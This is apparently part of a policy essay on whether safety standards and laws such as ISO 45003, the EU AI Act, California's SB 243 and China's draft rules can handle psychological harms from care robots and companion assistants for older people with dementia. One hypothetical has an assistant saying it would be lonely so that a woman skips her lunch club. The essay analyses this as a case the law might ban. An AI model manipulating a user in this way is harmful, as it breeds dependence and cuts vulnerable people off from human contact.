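In *“I’ll take care of you,” said the robot*, Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals (2019) argue that safety standards for robots disregard social and cognitive harms. They point out that a robot can pass every test and still frighten its user, and that product rules address immediate consequences more than long-term ones. They overlook the short clause on mental stress in ISO 13482, but there are five reasons to doubt that even a longer clause would work.

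Conversation with an AI system may have no threshold at which harm begins. Engineers can limit the force of a robot's arm because they can measure the force at which pain starts, but nobody has identified a length of conversation at which harm starts. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, longer use was associated with worse outcomes, but the researchers fitted straight lines to the data, which would not reveal a threshold even if one existed. The lack of a threshold would not necessarily prevent regulators from setting limits. Radiation protection assumes that every dose carries some risk, and regulators still limit doses and require exposure to be as low as reasonably achievable.

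Unlike radiation, conversation is something the user wants. Nine of the 14 people in van Maris and colleagues' study said they would like to use the robot every day. If a maker cut off the woman's assistant after 30 minutes to limit her "exposure", it would take away something she enjoys to prevent a harm she may never suffer. There is also little evidence that harm builds up. Attachment to Pepper did not grow over eight sessions, the chatbot trial lasted 28 days, and the longest study that Satake and colleagues reviewed lasted four months. The woman might live with her assistant for five years, much longer than any study described here.

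There is stronger evidence that the same feature can both comfort and deceive. The people who found Pepper's emotions deceptive also thought they made it pleasant. In the chatbot trial, voices were associated with slightly better outcomes than text, but this advantage faded with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals note that designers can give a robot personality by making its behaviour imperfect and less predictable, but some therapies for autistic children depend on the robot being predictable.

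Under the three-step method, a designer would start by removing the dangerous feature, which here would remove the comfort as well. The benefit-risk analysis in ISO 14971 suits such cases better, since doctors accept side effects from treatments that work. But the manufacturer would have to show the benefit first, and Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use of care robots.

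An assistant may also harm a relationship. If the daughter visits less because the assistant keeps her mother company, this is harm under Guide 51 only if somebody's health suffers. The evidence that machines displace human contact is still indirect. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, describes displacement as documented in some groups but not measured across the population. In the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Murayama and Takase, people with few human contacts seemed to gain the most. The same assistant might therefore help an isolated man but reduce the visits a woman receives from her attentive family. If a manufacturer made one estimate for the whole product, it would average these effects and be inaccurate for both people.

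Finally, a person with dementia may be unable to report the harm. Researchers have often made this problem worse. Satake and colleagues reviewed only people without cognitive impairment, van Maris and colleagues excluded the two lowest scorers, and in the PARO trial relatives gave consent and staff rated the symptoms. *Implementation Outcomes for Agitation Detection Technologies in People with Dementia* describes a camera study that reported privacy concerns but did not specify whether they came from people with dementia, relatives or staff. Yet Mr Schwarz explained his objection clearly. Often the problem for people with mild dementia is that nobody asks them. When dementia is more advanced, a carer would have to look for signs, such as the person leaving whenever the robot enters the room.

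### The workplace comparison and monitoring after sale

Defenders of the hazard method can reply that it already covers psychological harm. ISO 45003, published in 2021, is a guide for employers on psychological health at work. It treats heavy workloads, lack of control, bullying and isolation as hazards, and employers assess how likely workers are to be exposed to them and how severe the resulting ill health could be. Employers should first change how the work is organised, then train people to cope, and then help those who have become ill. That order resembles the three-step method.

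Much of the case against hazard requirements would also apply to overwork, which has no sharp threshold and does its damage over months, and some people love the job that is exhausting them. Employers can still identify and reduce the danger, so ISO 45003 is a good answer to the claim that hazard requirements cannot handle gradual psychological harm.

The comparison is weaker for someone at home. An employer can survey 200 staff, examine sickness records and change a rota, and workers can complain themselves or through a union. The maker of the woman's assistant does not control her social life and may never speak to her. A care company that runs the system in 1,000 homes is more like an employer, because it has staff who visit and enough clients to notice a pattern. ISO 45003 is also guidance with no pass mark, so its existence does not show that employers who follow it have healthier staff.

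Better measurement could catch some of the harms that hazard requirements miss. A care company could record how often each client sees or speaks to other people before installing an assistant, and again every few months afterward. To test whether the conversation feature caused any change, it could randomly give half of its consenting clients an assistant that chats and the other half a version that only makes calls and gives reminders. If clients have an average of three visits a week, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the company would need about 140 homes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of one visit every two weeks.

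That is a manageable trial, smaller than the one by Fang and colleagues. It would also produce a number that a standard could use, for example by requiring makers to investigate if clients lose more than a stated amount of contact. Someone would still have to decide how many lost visits are acceptable in exchange for an improvement in clients' mood.

Monitoring for these harms can add to the surveillance. A sensor on the front door could count visitors, and software could search the woman's conversations for signs of dependence, but both would collect more information about her private life. A monthly talk with her and her daughter would intrude less. It would also let her say that she dislikes the camera, which a log of her movements would not reliably show.

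### Laws on manipulation, companions and mental health

Some lawmakers have acted without waiting for better measures, by banning certain conduct, requiring specific notices, or adding mental health to the harms that a maker must consider.

| Law | Main requirement | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | No AI that exploits age, disability or a social or economic situation to distort someone's behaviour in a significantly harmful way | Ban since February 2025, fines since August 2025 |
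| EU toy safety regulation of 2025 | Toys must not endanger children's health, including their mental health | From August 2030 |
| California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243 | Notices that the chatbot is not human, a procedure for users at risk of suicide, and extra protection for children | Since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI interaction services | Duties to limit dependence and protect users in distress | Since July 2026 |

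The dates show when regulators or users can act, not how often they have done so. Only the toy regulation cannot yet be enforced.

The AI Act's ban suits gradual harm better than most product rules do. It covers AI that distorts behaviour, even if nobody intended it to, and the Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban might apply if the woman's assistant said it would be lonely without her whenever she planned to go to her lunch club, and she stopped going. But a regulator would have to show that the harm was significant or reasonably likely to be so, which again raises the problem of measuring it. An assistant that kept her at home merely by being good company would probably be lawful.

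The toy regulation keeps the hazard method but extends it to children's mental health. Manufacturers must assess a toy's dangers before they sell it, and for digital toys this includes mental health risks where appropriate. The assessment would have to cover a talking bear that tells a child it has feelings. The standards bodies have until 2030 to work out how to test for such a risk. No equivalent clause protects an adult with dementia who uses the same bear.

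China's approach is more specific about older people. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025, and the final wording may differ. Under the draft, providers could not make replacing human contact or causing dependence a design goal. They had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, help older users name an emergency contact, and tell that person if the user's life or health was in danger. The draft also prohibited services that imitate an older user's relatives. A hazard assessment might weigh the comfort a widow takes in hearing her husband's voice against the deception, but this rule would prohibit the imitation in every case.

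The two-hour reminder is easier to test than a duty to avoid dependence, but no trial has justified the two-hour threshold. A lonely man who talks for 90 minutes every night would never receive the reminder, while a woman who enjoys a three-hour conversation once a month would.

Most of the duties in California's SB 243 are testable in the same way. Operators of companion chatbots must publish a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know that a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the child should take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law exempts simple voice-controlled speakers, but not those that keep up a relationship with the user over time and produce replies likely to stir emotion. It could therefore cover an assistant that chats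 with the woman every evening.

For adults, however, the operator has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The AI Act has a similar duty of disclosure, but under its preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability when a system is meant for them. California's test has no such adjustment, so if most people could recognise the voice as synthetic, the operator would not have to tell the woman, even if she believed every evening that she was talking to a neighbour.
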